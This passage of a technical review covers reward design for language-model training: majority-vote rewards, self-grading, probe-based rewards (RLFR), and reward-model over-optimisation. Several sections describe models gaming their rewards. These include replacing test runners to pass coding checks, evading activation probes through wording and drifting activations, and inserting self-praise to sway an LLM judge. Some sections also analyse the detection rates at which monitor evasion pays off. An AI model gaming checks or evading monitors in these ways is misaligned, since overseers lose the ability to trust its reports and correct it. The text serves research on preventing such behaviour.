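He and colleagues found no collapse when they trained on few problems. They ran majority-vote training for 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems. Training remained stable on sets of 32 and 128, but on sets of 512 or more, the reward rose as correctness fell. Three repetitions of the smaller runs showed the same difference between 32 and 512 problems.

Their explanation is that a small set of problems makes the model memorise particular answers without changing its general behaviour. The KL divergence from the starting model supports this, reaching 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512, but it does not prove that drift causes collapse.

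Test-time training fits within this limit. The developer trains the model on the problems it has to solve, still without their answers. When He and colleagues did this with the 40 problems of AMC 2023, a mathematics competition, accuracy rose and then levelled off. It also rose on a competition that was not part of the training.

They then chose 32 problems on which the starting model's most common answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, every pseudo-label was wrong and the votes were converging, so training was reinforcing errors. Accuracy on the two competitions still improved. A stable run is therefore not evidence that the reinforced answers were correct.

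He et al. trained a separate copy of the model on each of 25 problems, this time rewarding average log-probability. In 22 cases, the model grew more confident but its most likely answer stayed right or stayed wrong. The answer changed from wrong to right in two cases and from right to wrong in one. In a further test, they trained on six problems where the highest-scoring solution was usually wrong, and the model's answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right. These were the same two problems that had become correct in the earlier test, so they were favourable cases and are weak evidence of how often such transfer occurs.

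### Evidence that the early gains are real

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) points out that the most common of 64 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was correct on 66.4% of MATH500 problems before TTRL training and on 85.2% afterwards. The trained model's average accuracy on single answers was also above 66.4%. If training had only pushed the model towards its initial most common answer on each problem, its average accuracy could not have risen above 66.4%, so something learned on one problem must have helped with others.

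Wilson and colleagues attribute this to batching. Each update sums the gradients from a whole batch, and a problem's own gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong pseudo-label therefore has little effect unless many wrong labels push the weights in the same direction.

Suppose a batch has 256 problems, and each adds one unit to the update in the same useful direction. Suppose 64 of them have wrong labels, and each of those also adds one unit of error at right angles to that direction. The errors add up to 64 units if they all point the same way, but only to about √64 = 8 units if their directions are unrelated, as in a random walk.

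Wilson and colleagues compared updates from majority votes with updates from correct answers, using the same sampled text. They measured similarity by the cosine, which is 1 when two updates point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. On Qwen3-4B-Base, two correct-answer updates computed from different problems had a cosine of 0.606, while a majority-vote update and a correct-answer update had a cosine of 0.600. After correcting for the noise from sampling different problems, the cosine between the two kinds of update was 1 within the margin of error on all five models tested.

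In a further test, flipping up to 30% of the correct-answer rewards at random left the direction of the update intact. Flipping the same share by length, so that the longest correct answers were penalised and the shortest incorrect ones rewarded, destroyed it. Rewarding self-certainty fell measurably short of the correct-answer direction, because it favours confident writing on every problem. These results suggest that the pattern of a reward's errors matters more than their number.

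Wilson and colleagues had to leave out of the comparison any problem whose sampled answers were all right or all wrong, because a correct-answer reward produces no update on such problems. On Qwen3-4B-Base, this removed 92 of 256 problems. The omission is important because majority voting may still reward a wrong answer on those problems, including ones that the model never solves.

They call the agreement local, and training with correct answers still gave better final results. Among trained checkpoints, they measured whether errors aligned only at steps 10 and 20, whereas training with He and colleagues' most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps. They expect majority voting to fail when the same misconception affects many problems, or when training repeats the same problems until errors accumulate. The second prediction is hard to reconcile with He and colleagues' stable runs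 on 32 problems, unless the model changed so little that the accumulated errors did not destabilise it.

The two studies are otherwise compatible. Early in training, unrelated mistakes can cancel out, leaving a useful update. Later, the model may have less to learn from agreement, and its repeated errors may become more alike. Neither study directly tests this explanation of the transition. According to *Checking the Checkers*, various adjustments that add no outside information can delay collapse, but they cannot correct a consensus that is systematically wrong. An external checker can correct it when the task allows one.

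### Models that judge their own text

A model can also grade its own answers as it would grade anyone else's. *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, a 2024 paper by Yuan, Pang and colleagues, describes an early example. Typically, the model writes several answers and grades them, and training then makes the higher-graded ones more likely. Wang and colleagues warn that an AI judge's blind spots and preferences for certain wording carry over into the reward. A model that judges its own answers is likely to have the same preferences when it writes them.

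Grades can rise without any training in a self-refinement loop, where a model drafts an answer, grades it and revises it with the same weights throughout. Suppose every draft has a true quality of 6, and the grader overrates or underrates each one by a point with equal probability. If the loop keeps the draft with the highest grade, the expected grade is 6.5 after two drafts and about 6.9 after four, though the quality is still 6. The grade rises because the loop selects drafts that the grader overrates. If the grader also sees earlier drafts or grades, it can grade the same text differently, even with unchanged weights, because its prompt has changed.

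Self-grading worked better in an experiment by He and colleagues, where checking an answer was much easier than finding one. They trained two small Qwen3 models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Each model proposed an expression and then judged whether it was correct, and that verdict was the reward. This produced higher accuracy on new puzzles than rewarding average log-probability.

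Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate, which He and colleagues interpret as the student exploiting the grader. Accuracy then recovered and settled above 0.5, while the share of correct solutions kept rising. The result also depended on the wording of the grading prompt. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model learned with only one of the two prompts they tried, but a version already trained to follow instructions learned with both and improved from just over 60% to more than 80%.

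He et al. expect rewards of this kind to scale better than confidence or agreement, because arithmetic remains easy to check as solutions improve. That advantage comes from the task, whereas a model checking the truth of a biography it wrote, with no source to consult, relies on the same memory that produced the claims.

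## Scoring with internal probes on a frozen copy of the model

A model's activations can contain information about whether a claim is true, even when the model does not use that information to write or grade text. A probe can extract some of it and turn it into a training score. Prasad and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies how neural networks work internally, used this idea to build a training method called RLFR (reinforcement learning from feature rewards). Their student is Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open 12-billion-parameter model from Google, and its training scores come from probes that read a frozen copy of it.

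One of their tests compared the probes with the model's own written grades. For each false claim their system detected, the untrained Gemma drafted 256 possible corrections or retractions. The chosen draft dealt with the error in 34% of cases when the probes chose, and in 22% when Gemma chose by grading the drafts out of ten. In an earlier version of the project, training on Gemma's grades led the student to make more false claims. Prasad and colleagues did not repeat that experiment with the final method.

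### From web searches to a reward

The labels came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The untrained Gemma wrote four answers to each of about 21,000 questions on subjects such as biography, medicine and law. Gemini listed the checkable claims in each answer, about 65 on average, and checked every claim twice with web search. If the two checks disagreed, the claim counted as undecided. Of roughly 5 million claims, 65% were supported, 23% were unsupported and 12% were undecided.

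Prasad and colleagues then trained two probes to reproduce these labels from Gemma's activations. The localisation probe marks which neighbouring tokens belong to the same claim. The classification probe estimates the probability that the claim is unsupported, and the system flags the claim if the estimate is at least 0.7.

The model re-examines each flagged claim in a separate prompt. It can maintain, correct or retract the claim, and it writes a short passage carrying out its choice. If the claim gives a wrong date, a correction supplies another date, while a retraction only withdraws the wrong one. The untrained Gemma did this poorly. It tried to correct 48% of the unsupported claims, but of the corrections Gemini graded, only 15% fixed the error. It retracted 13% of the claims, and 69% of those retractions withdrew the right thing. Gemini's grades became the training data for two reward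 probes, one for corrections and one for retractions.

Reinforcement learning then repeats these steps:

1. The student writes answers to a batch of questions.
2. The frozen copy processes the answers, and the localisation and classification probes use its activations to flag doubtful claims.
3. The student writes 32 possible interventions for each flagged claim.
4. The frozen copy processes each intervention, and the matching reward probe estimates the probability that it succeeded.
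5. A policy-gradient update makes the higher-scoring interventions more likely.

The reward probes estimate only whether an intervention deals with the error, so the frozen copy also acts as a written judge of other qualities. An intervention scores −0.2 if it is illegible or badly formatted. It scores 0 if it does not address the specific claim, or if it mentions the correction exercise itself. A correction that passes these checks earns its probe score, limited to the range 0.1 to 0.95. A retraction earns

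0.65 × (probe score − λ)

with the bracket limited to the same range. Retractions earn less because they are easier to write than corrections. The adjustable penalty λ starts at zero and rises when retractions make up more than 40% of the usable interventions. With λ = 0.1 and a probe score of 0.9, a correction earns 0.9 and a retraction earns 0.52.

The student still began with the easier option, retraction. After 60 steps, it correctly retracted 50% of the false claims that the system caught and fixed fewer than 3%, down from 4% before training. By the final step, 360, it fixed about 17% and correctly retracted 36%.

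Prasad and colleagues also used a KL penalty, but they replaced its reference model with the current student every 192 steps, so only the evaluator kept its original weights throughout.

### Where the 58% comes from

The complete system, which combines the trained student with interventions during writing, reduced hallucinations by 58% on 999 test questions. As the student writes, the probes flag claims, the student drafts 32 interventions for each flagged claim, and the system inserts the best one into the answer before the student continues. The table shows the average number of unsupported claims per answer over three random seeds.

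| Stage | Unsupported claims per answer | Contribution to the reduction (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.5 | – |
| Trained student, nothing inserted | 15.8 | 10 |
| Trained student, interventions inserted | 9.6 | 35 |
| Not counting claims that were fixed or retracted | 7.4 | 13 |

The 10 points are a by-product of training, which rewarded the interventions and not the original answers. The 35 points come from the effect of inserted interventions on later text. A student that has just corrected an early mistake is less likely to build on it, and may also become more careful in general. The last 13 points are the errors that interventions dealt with directly, minus the harm done to true claims the probes wrongly flagged.

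Much of this reduction does not depend on training. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge in a summary on Goodfire's website that the untrained Gemma, with the same probes and inserted interventions, achieved an overall reduction of about 31%, about 25 points of which came from the effect on later text. The trained student reached about 57% when it drafted a single intervention per claim, so training added roughly 26 points. Ordinary fine-tuning on the reward probes' training data reached 39%, though in one run only.

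Training alone did not change the number of claims per answer, but inserting interventions lowered it from about 63 to 59, so some of the 35 points may come from the student making fewer claims. The share of unsupported claims also fell, from about 28% for the starting model to 16%. Making fewer claims would explain that drop only if the student mainly left out unsupported ones.

The student also learned from the reward to abandon true claims that the probes had flagged by mistake. Before training, Gemma maintained more than a third of these claims. After training, it maintained almost none and instead corrected or retracted about one true claim per answer. The reward gave no credit for maintaining a claim, even a true one, so the student had no reason to. Freezing the probes could not prevent this behaviour, because the fault was in how the reward used their scores.

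In about 3% of answers, an inserted intervention disrupted the rest of the text. In an answer about the American court case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the student correctly changed one detail, later inserted a statement denying knowledge of the case, and then alternated between discussing the case and retracting its earlier statements.

### Cost and the choice of grader

Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini would have cost $344,000, about 90 times as much, counting only search fees of $35 per thousand requests for 32,768 interventions per step. The $3,800 figure is approximate, since the website summary gives the cost of training as about $2,500 for 360 steps.

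The $3,800 leaves out the cost of the labels used to train the probes. Checking the claims took about a million requests to Gemini, and grading the interventions took another 660,000. At the same price, these would cost around $58,000. With that included, a first run is between five and six times cheaper than using Gemini for the rewards. Later runs can reuse the probes, so the saving would grow.

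Gemini also did the final evaluation, with the same prompts and search tools that had produced the labels. If it wrongly accepts a certain kind of correction, the probes will tend to accept it too, training will encourage the student to write it, and the evaluation will count it as a success. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 random examples by hand, repeating the searches themselves, but do not report how often they disagreed with Gemini. Gemini also judged a blind comparison of whole answers, in which the trained student's answer won 508 times out of 999. Scores on ten standard benchmarks, which do not rely on Gemini, changed little. The largest drop was from 69.2% to 67.2% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

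### What the frozen copy adds

Prasad and colleagues argue that no gradient can pass through the probes because they run on a frozen copy, so the student learns to write better text instead of manipulating its activations. But under policy gradient, no gradient would pass through the probes even if they read the student's current activations.

Freezing does prevent the scores from drifting through shared weights. If the probes read the live student, a false correction could come to score higher without any change in its wording. Policy gradient does not directly optimise for such a change, but may still favour it. When an output scores well partly because of the activations that accompany it, the update strengthens the computation that produced both, which can affect how the model represents other text.

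Models can be trained to defeat monitors of their own activations, so scoring with a frozen copy is a reasonable precaution. Prasad and colleagues report no training run with the probes on the live student, so it is unknown whether the precaution made a difference in RLFR. A direct test would train two students with the same probes and settings, one scored on the frozen copy's activations and the other on its own.

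A transfer test after training compared the reward probes reading the frozen copy with the same probes reading the trained student. In both cases, the probes chose the best of 32 interventions for each flagged claim, and those interventions fixed or correctly retracted about 55% of the false claims caught. Developers can therefore run the finished system without keeping a second 12-billion-parameter model in memory.

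The test is weaker evidence about drift than it looks. It compares rankings, so it would miss a change that raised all 32 scores equally. It is also not very sensitive, because a single unselected intervention succeeded 52% of the time, which leaves little room for a damaged probe to do worse. More importantly, training did not reward the student for changing its activations, because the reward came from the frozen copy. The test therefore cannot show what would have happened if the probes had read the live student.

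The same limit applies to Prasad and colleagues' conclusion that the student found it easier to learn the intended behaviour than to evade the probes. Their results support this only for evasion through wording, which was open to the student throughout. Evasion through activations could not have raised the reward, so the experiment did not test it. Prasad and colleagues caution that further optimisation might change the outcome. The share of errors fixed was still rising when training stopped, so the experiment does not show where over-optimisation would begin.

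### A correctness probe that failed as a reward

A much smaller experiment had the opposite result. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford University course project, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on the Countdown number puzzle. They fitted a linear probe to the model's activations at the end of its reasoning, just before its answer. On new problems, the probe scored a random correct solution higher than a random incorrect one 98% of the time. Using the probe to pick the best of 16 finished answers per problem gave 67.0% accuracy, compared with 54.9% for a single attempt.

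Yeung and Ramaswamy then used the probe's score as the only reward for 100 steps of policy-gradient training. Run A started from a model that had already been trained by reinforcement learning with correct answers. The probe's training data had come from this model's outputs. Run B started from an earlier version that had only been fine-tuned on examples. A program checked the answers throughout, but the results did not affect training.

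| Step | Probe score, run A | Checker's score, run A | Probe score, run B | Checker's score, run B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| 40 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.17 |

In both runs, the probe score rose almost to its maximum while the answers got worse. In run A, the checker's score fell by 25 points during training. The fall was larger, from 55.0% to 23.6%, in a later evaluation that counted only the first answer in each output. In run B, accuracy on the same measure fell from 29.0% to 7.3%.

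Yeung and Ramaswamy describe the scorer as a frozen reference model, but they reloaded it each round from the student's latest checkpoint. The probe's weights stayed fixed, while its input activations came from a model that changed every round. This setup is closer to a live evaluator with a delay than to RLFR's fixed copy, so drift could have contributed to the collapse.

Wording seems to have been the main cause. Correct solutions in the probe's training data tended to have a recognisable style, with phrases such as "step by step" and numbered stages. Yeung and Ramaswamy counted how many of seven such features appeared in each output. In the model trained on correct answers, 15% of outputs contained at least three, and the count correlated with correctness at 0.32. By the end of run B, every output contained at least three, and the correlation had fallen to 0.03. When asked to make 25 from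 62, 58, 89 and 68, the model answered (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which is 84. A frozen copy would probably have overrated such outputs too, because the probe had associated this style with correctness before training began.

There is weaker evidence that the model's internal workings also changed. Yeung and Ramaswamy added the probe's direction to the activations during generation and compared the effect on accuracy with that of a random direction. Before the probe was used as a reward, the difference ranged from −7 to +2 points, depending on the strength. After run A, it was +8 points at one strength, but +4 and −5 at two others. With only about a hundred test problems, the change could easily be noise.

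The result comes from two runs of a half-billion-parameter model on one puzzle. That is enough to show that a probe with high accuracy before training can still be an unsafe reward. Probe rewards don't always fail, because RLFR also rewarded probe scores through policy gradient and did not collapse. The two projects differ in too many ways to conclude that the frozen copy made the difference. RLFR used a model 24 times larger, reward probes trained on hundreds of thousands of graded interventions, written checks on the student's text, and a KL penalty with 20 times the weight.

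Yeung and Ramaswamy had better results when they kept the checker in the reward. In one version, they multiplied the checker's score by the probe's. The checker gives a wrong answer at most 0.1, so the reward for a wrong answer could not exceed 0.1, however high the probe scored it. In another, the student wrote eight solutions, and only the four with the highest probe scores contributed to the update. The first version reached 61.1% accuracy and the second 59.8%, compared with 58.3% for training on the checker alone. Neither gain was statistically significant when they used one output per problem, but neither version collapsed. Both need a checker, which developers lack for open-ended tasks such as writing biographies.

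### Penalising or discarding flagged samples

A probe can also act as a monitor alongside another reward. When it flags an output as likely gaming, training can either subtract a penalty from the reward or leave the output out of the update (screening). *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compared the two using a probe that read the live student, Qwen3-4B. It ran each experiment with ten random seeds, so it provides the strongest evidence of the three studies on how often training fails.

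Wong and colleagues used programming as their main task. A solution earned 3 points for passing its tests and 0.5 for code that compiled. The student could replace the function that ran the tests and earn both rewards without solving the problem. The researchers trained the probe on other datasets and subtracted a penalty whenever it flagged a solution. In most runs, the student still learned to game the tests, and the trained models' real programming ability fell slightly below that of the untrained model.

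They then gave the same text to the trained student and the starting model, and compared the probe's scores. If the probe misses gaming on the starting model, the wording is responsible. If it gives a lower score on the trained student, the student's activations have changed. In every run with a probe penalty, the student first learned to game the tests in ways the probe missed from the outset, and its activations shifted only after gaming had become common. The average shift was −0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% confidence interval −0.37 to −0.12).

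This is the best available evidence on what a frozen copy would add. The shift shows that drift can occur under policy gradient, and a frozen copy would have kept that drift from affecting the reward. But it would not have stopped the earlier stage, which was enough for gaming to take over. The evidence is indirect because Wong and colleagues did not train a student against a frozen probe, and such a student might have developed differently.

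Activations can also shift when behaviour looks good. Wong et al. trained another probe on gamed solutions from three earlier runs of the same task. When they repeated those three runs with the probe, it prevented gaming entirely and activations did not shift. In seven runs with new seeds, it still suppressed gaming, but activations shifted by an average of −0.32. A developer who looked only at the student's behaviour would not have noticed that the probe was becoming less reliable.

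The pattern of a monitor's errors mattered as well as their number, as Wilson and colleagues found for majority-vote rewards. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by taking the true labels and reversing some at random. Simulated monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time prevented gaming at least as well as real ones that had been equally or more accurate before training. Random errors give the student nothing to exploit. If the penalty is 3 points and the monitor catches 90% of gamed solutions, gaming earns on average

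3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

while an honest attempt earns about 1.25, by Wong and colleagues' estimate. With a real probe, the student can find solutions that the probe catches less often. On the same figures, gaming becomes the better strategy once the detection rate falls below 75%.

Screening out flagged solutions gives the student less information about the probe than penalising them does. Suppose one correct solution and two gamed ones each earn 3.5, a wrong one earns 0.5, and the probe flags one of the gamed solutions. A penalty of 3 lowers the flagged solution to 0.5. The mean is then 2, so the update makes the flagged solution less likely and the unflagged gamed one more likely, which teaches the student to avoid being flagged. With screening, the flagged solution is removed and the mean of the rest is 2.5. The update still makes the unflagged gamed solution more likely, but it does not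 directly make the flagged one less likely.

The results fit this account. Screening with a probe eliminated the shift in activations, but in some runs the model still learned to game the tests through wording that the probe missed. Screening gave no benefit when the monitor was a language-model judge.

Stronger penalties involve a trade-off. Runs ended in gaming less often when the monitor's share of the total reward was larger early in training (correlation −0.65). A larger share was also weakly associated with larger shifts in activations (correlation 0.24 in magnitude). With the heaviest penalty, which was proportional to the probe's score, 40% of runs degenerated until the student wrote almost only incorrect solutions.

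Wong and colleagues tested a revised design on two other tasks. It combined screening, a lower flagging threshold and easier training questions. On medical questions, where the student could gain reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, the original probe penalty had no effect. The revised design cut this agreement by 22 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole, and lowered performance by about one point.

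The other task was writing biographies, where the student could earn more reward by adding false details. This is close to the problem RLFR addressed, but the probe did much worse. It had detected 68% of hallucinations in its training data, yet it caught only about 30% of the gamed biographies as gaming emerged. The revised design reduced gaming by 9 points and did slightly better without screening. A separate language model worked far better as the monitor. With a more capable judge, a lower threshold and easier questions, gaming fell by 86 points.

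## Frozen reward models and over-optimisation

The usual way of training a language model on human preferences also relies on a frozen evaluator. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model to their choices. The developers then freeze the reward model and train the student against its scores. The standard fitting rule, the Bradley–Terry model, sets the probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b at

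P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp( m_φ(b) − m_φ(a) ))

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of two points means about 88%.

The student cannot alter a frozen reward model, but it can learn to produce answers that the reward model overrates. In a case study from *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), the reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies, so a student could earn reward by apologising.

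Such an error can be very hard to notice before training. In an example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a starting model gives answers A and B a probability of 49% each, and answer C 2%. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model's score is 0.6 times the quality plus 0.4 times an irrelevant feature, which is 1 for C and 0 for the others, so the scores are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. The reward model looks sound on the starting model's usual answers because it correctly ranks A above B, and C rarely appears.

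As with majority-vote rewards, the optimum under a KL penalty of weight β is the starting model with its probabilities reweighted by exp(score/β).

| Training | Probability of A | Probability of C | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| β = 0.1 | 78% | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| β = 0.02 | 14% | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

The stronger penalty moves probability mainly from B to A, and the answers improve. With the weaker penalty, most of the probability goes to C, and the resulting student gets the highest score even though its answers are the worst.

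### Measuring over-optimisation with a gold reward model

Tracking real quality throughout training would require people to rate a great many answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred, and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then optimised the answers of a GPT-3 model against a frozen proxy and tracked both scores. The gold score takes the place of q, and the proxy score is m_φ.

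They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling leaves the student's weights alone. The student writes n answers to a prompt, and the software keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The KL divergence from the starting model is then log n − (n − 1)/n. The alternative was reinforcement learning, which changes the weights. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these formulas fitted the gold score:

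best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in average gold score over the starting model. The coefficient α sets how quickly quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces the gain. This β is a fitted number, unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty.

With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the best-of-n formula becomes R = d − 0.1d². Its slope, 1 − 0.2d, reaches zero at d = 5, where the gain peaks at 2.5. The gain falls to 1.6 at d = 8 and to zero at d = 10. Beyond that point, the selected answers are worse than unselected ones. These coefficients are chosen only for easy arithmetic. Reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion answers per prompt, whereas Gao and colleagues tried at most 60,000, which gives a d of about 3.2.

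For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the gain disappears at about 2.7 times that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, for example, these distances are about 4.5 and 12.2. The formula probably fails very close to the starting model, where it gives an infinite slope.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and the formula then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so quality declined less under optimisation. More preference data also helped, though proxies of every size were little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A student with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

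Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual fall in the gold score mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting answers whose proxy score is two points higher then raises the gold score by one point on average, so half of the apparent improvement is noise, but quality never declines.

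The gold model stands in for human judges, so the experiment does not measure any gap between its scores and what people want. Ordinary training has no gold score, so a developer who sees only the proxy score cannot tell when quality has peaked. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore recommends testing the final system with human judgements kept out of training, along with adversarial prompts and safety tests.

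### What later work confirms and revises

The same rise and fall appears with other kinds of evaluator. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward came from rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. In a run on medical questions, the gold score on questions unlike those in training peaked at 31.2% around step 240. It then declined while the proxy score kept rising to 72%, and the gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points. In a run on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

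Over-optimisation also occurs in direct alignment methods, which train the student on preference pairs without first fitting a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve.

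But optimising against an imperfect proxy doesn't always make quality rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which quality can also improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover. For example, a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so using it for best-of-n selection does no harm.

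The main revision concerns how far optimisation can usefully go with a given amount of preference data. Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for this. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one in a simplified setting where the quality of each answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution. Leaving out a factor for how much of the data is relevant to a given prompt, the largest possible gain is roughly

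σ · √( 2 · min(K, log M) )

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the permitted KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons. The best of n such draws lies about σ√(2 log n) above the average. Selecting it takes a KL divergence of about log n, which gives the limit in K. The limit in M arises because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers and provide no information about the rest. Once K exceeds log M, moving further from the starting model adds risk but no useful information.

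If the best achievable gold score grows with √(log M), where M is the number of preference comparisons, then preference data has steeply diminishing returns. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises log M from 6.4 to 12.6, which raises that score by only about 40%. Aouad and colleagues tested the rule over that range, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. Each proxy's best gold score closely followed √(log M), even when they added noise to the preference labels, though log M fitted about equally well for the smallest proxies. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model and did not train a student. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a KL budget based on log M may not suit it.

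### What the reference model limits

The second frozen model in RLHF, the reference in the KL penalty, does not correct the reward model's errors. In the three-answer example, the penalty keeps C's probability down only because C was rare at the start.

Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without the penalty, then tested its effect. At any given distance from the starting model, the gold score was about the same with or without the penalty, but the proxy score was higher with it, so the gap between the two scores was wider. The penalty therefore acted like early stopping, because it kept the student from moving as far but did not improve its answers at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

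Whether the penalty can contain the reward model's errors depends partly on how common extreme errors are. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, compare light-tailed errors, whose probability falls off quickly with size, with heavy-tailed ones. As a heavy-tailed example, suppose the starting model produces an answer overrated by at least x points with probability 1/x². Moving 1% of the student's probability onto answers overrated by 1,000 raises the average score by 10 and requires a KL divergence of only about 0.08. Moving it onto answers overrated by a million raises the average score by 10,000 and requires a KL divergence of about 0.22. In both cases, the other 99% of answers are no better than before. If the errors instead followed a normal distribution, which is light-tailed, with a standard deviation of one point, moving 1% onto answers overrated by 1,000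 would require a KL divergence of about 5,000, because the starting model would produce such answers so rarely.

Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors, a student can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the starting model. With light-tailed errors, they show that relaxing the penalty can lead to arbitrarily high quality, but this result depends on their model's assumptions. In the three-answer example, all the errors are small, yet relaxing the penalty still lowers quality because the most overrated answer is also the worst. The reward models they measured appeared to have light-tailed errors, though they caution that future sources of reward may not.

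A small reported KL divergence is also weak evidence that a model's answers have not become worse. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained for legal reasoning. Between steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The logged KL divergence stayed below 0.01 throughout. By the end of training, on a larger set of 320 questions, 141 answers had changed from right to wrong and only four from wrong to right. The answers had also become longer, with more citations and legal phrasing.

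The KL divergence logged at step 45 was only 0.00725. If that figure compares distributions of whole answers, the probability of any outcome could have changed by at most about six percentage points. The 17-point fall therefore suggests that the figure is an average per token, or that the small test exaggerated the fall. Developers who set a KL budget need to know whether their software reports divergence per token or per whole answer.

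### Why a better reward model is not enough

The theorem by Skalse and colleagues implies that a reward model can rank every individual answer correctly and still be hackable. Suppose answers X, Y and Z have qualities of 3, 2 and 0, and the reward model scores them 3, 1 and 0. A student that always gives Y averages a score of 1 and a quality of 2. A student that gives X and Z half the time each averages 1.5 on both. Changing from the first student to the second raises the average score but lowers the average quality.

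An average score is a weighted sum of the probabilities of different outcomes, so each reward has a single direction in which a small change to those probabilities improves it fastest. Unless two rewards share that direction, some change raises one and lowers the other. Skalse and colleagues prove this for environments with finitely many states and actions, where the reward depends only on the current state and action. They show that a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one is constant or both rank every policy identically. The result holds for any set of policies that contains an open region, meaning that the set includes some policy and every sufficiently small change to it.

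Many natural restrictions still leave a region of policies where the student can make small changes in every direction. Skalse and colleagues show that a proxy remains hackable even if we consider only policies with nearly the highest score, or only those that behave almost deterministically. By the same reasoning, a KL limit can reduce how much quality is lost, but it does not make a proxy unhackable if the reference model gives every possible answer some probability, because the student can still make such changes.

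By contrast, if a finite set of policies contains at least two that behave differently, then for any true reward there is some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. A developer choosing among ten finished models is choosing from such a set, though their own reward model may not be one of the unhackable proxies. The method of optimisation also matters. Best-of-n selection would never replace Y with an even mix of X and Z, because it always keeps the answer with the highest score.

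The definition is strict partly because it also counts harmless disagreements, such as a high-quality behaviour that gets a low score, even though training on the score is unlikely to produce that behaviour. Skalse and colleagues recommend treating a learned reward as an aid to training in a controlled setting, and checking the resulting policy before deployment.

### Self-praise in Qwen-AgentWorld

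Language-model judges also have exploitable errors. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by the Qwen team at Alibaba, reports that a student model learned to praise its own work. The student simulates computer environments by predicting what a terminal, website or phone would show after a given command or click. A judge model rates each prediction from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as factual accuracy and consistency, and the reward is five times the average rating.

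During training, the student began to insert claims into its predictions, for instance that an operation had succeeded and every field was correct. It also repeated key terms from the judge's instructions. Both behaviours raised its ratings without making the simulation more accurate.

In response, the Qwen team added programs that check some predictions and award either 0 or 25 points, and combined their scores with the judge's ratings at a ratio of one to nine. It told the judge to require an exact match for content that has only one correct form, so that praise there earns nothing. It also extracted the prediction from the student's output before grading, to keep praise in the student's reasoning from reaching the judge.

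The program checks alone would probably not have been enough. If the ratio gives the weights in a single reward, praise that raises the average rating from 3 to 4 adds 4.5 points, while failing a check subtracts 2.5. The exact-match rule addresses the problem more directly because it removes the judge's error instead of outweighing it, but it cannot cover content with many acceptable forms.

### Reward-seeking

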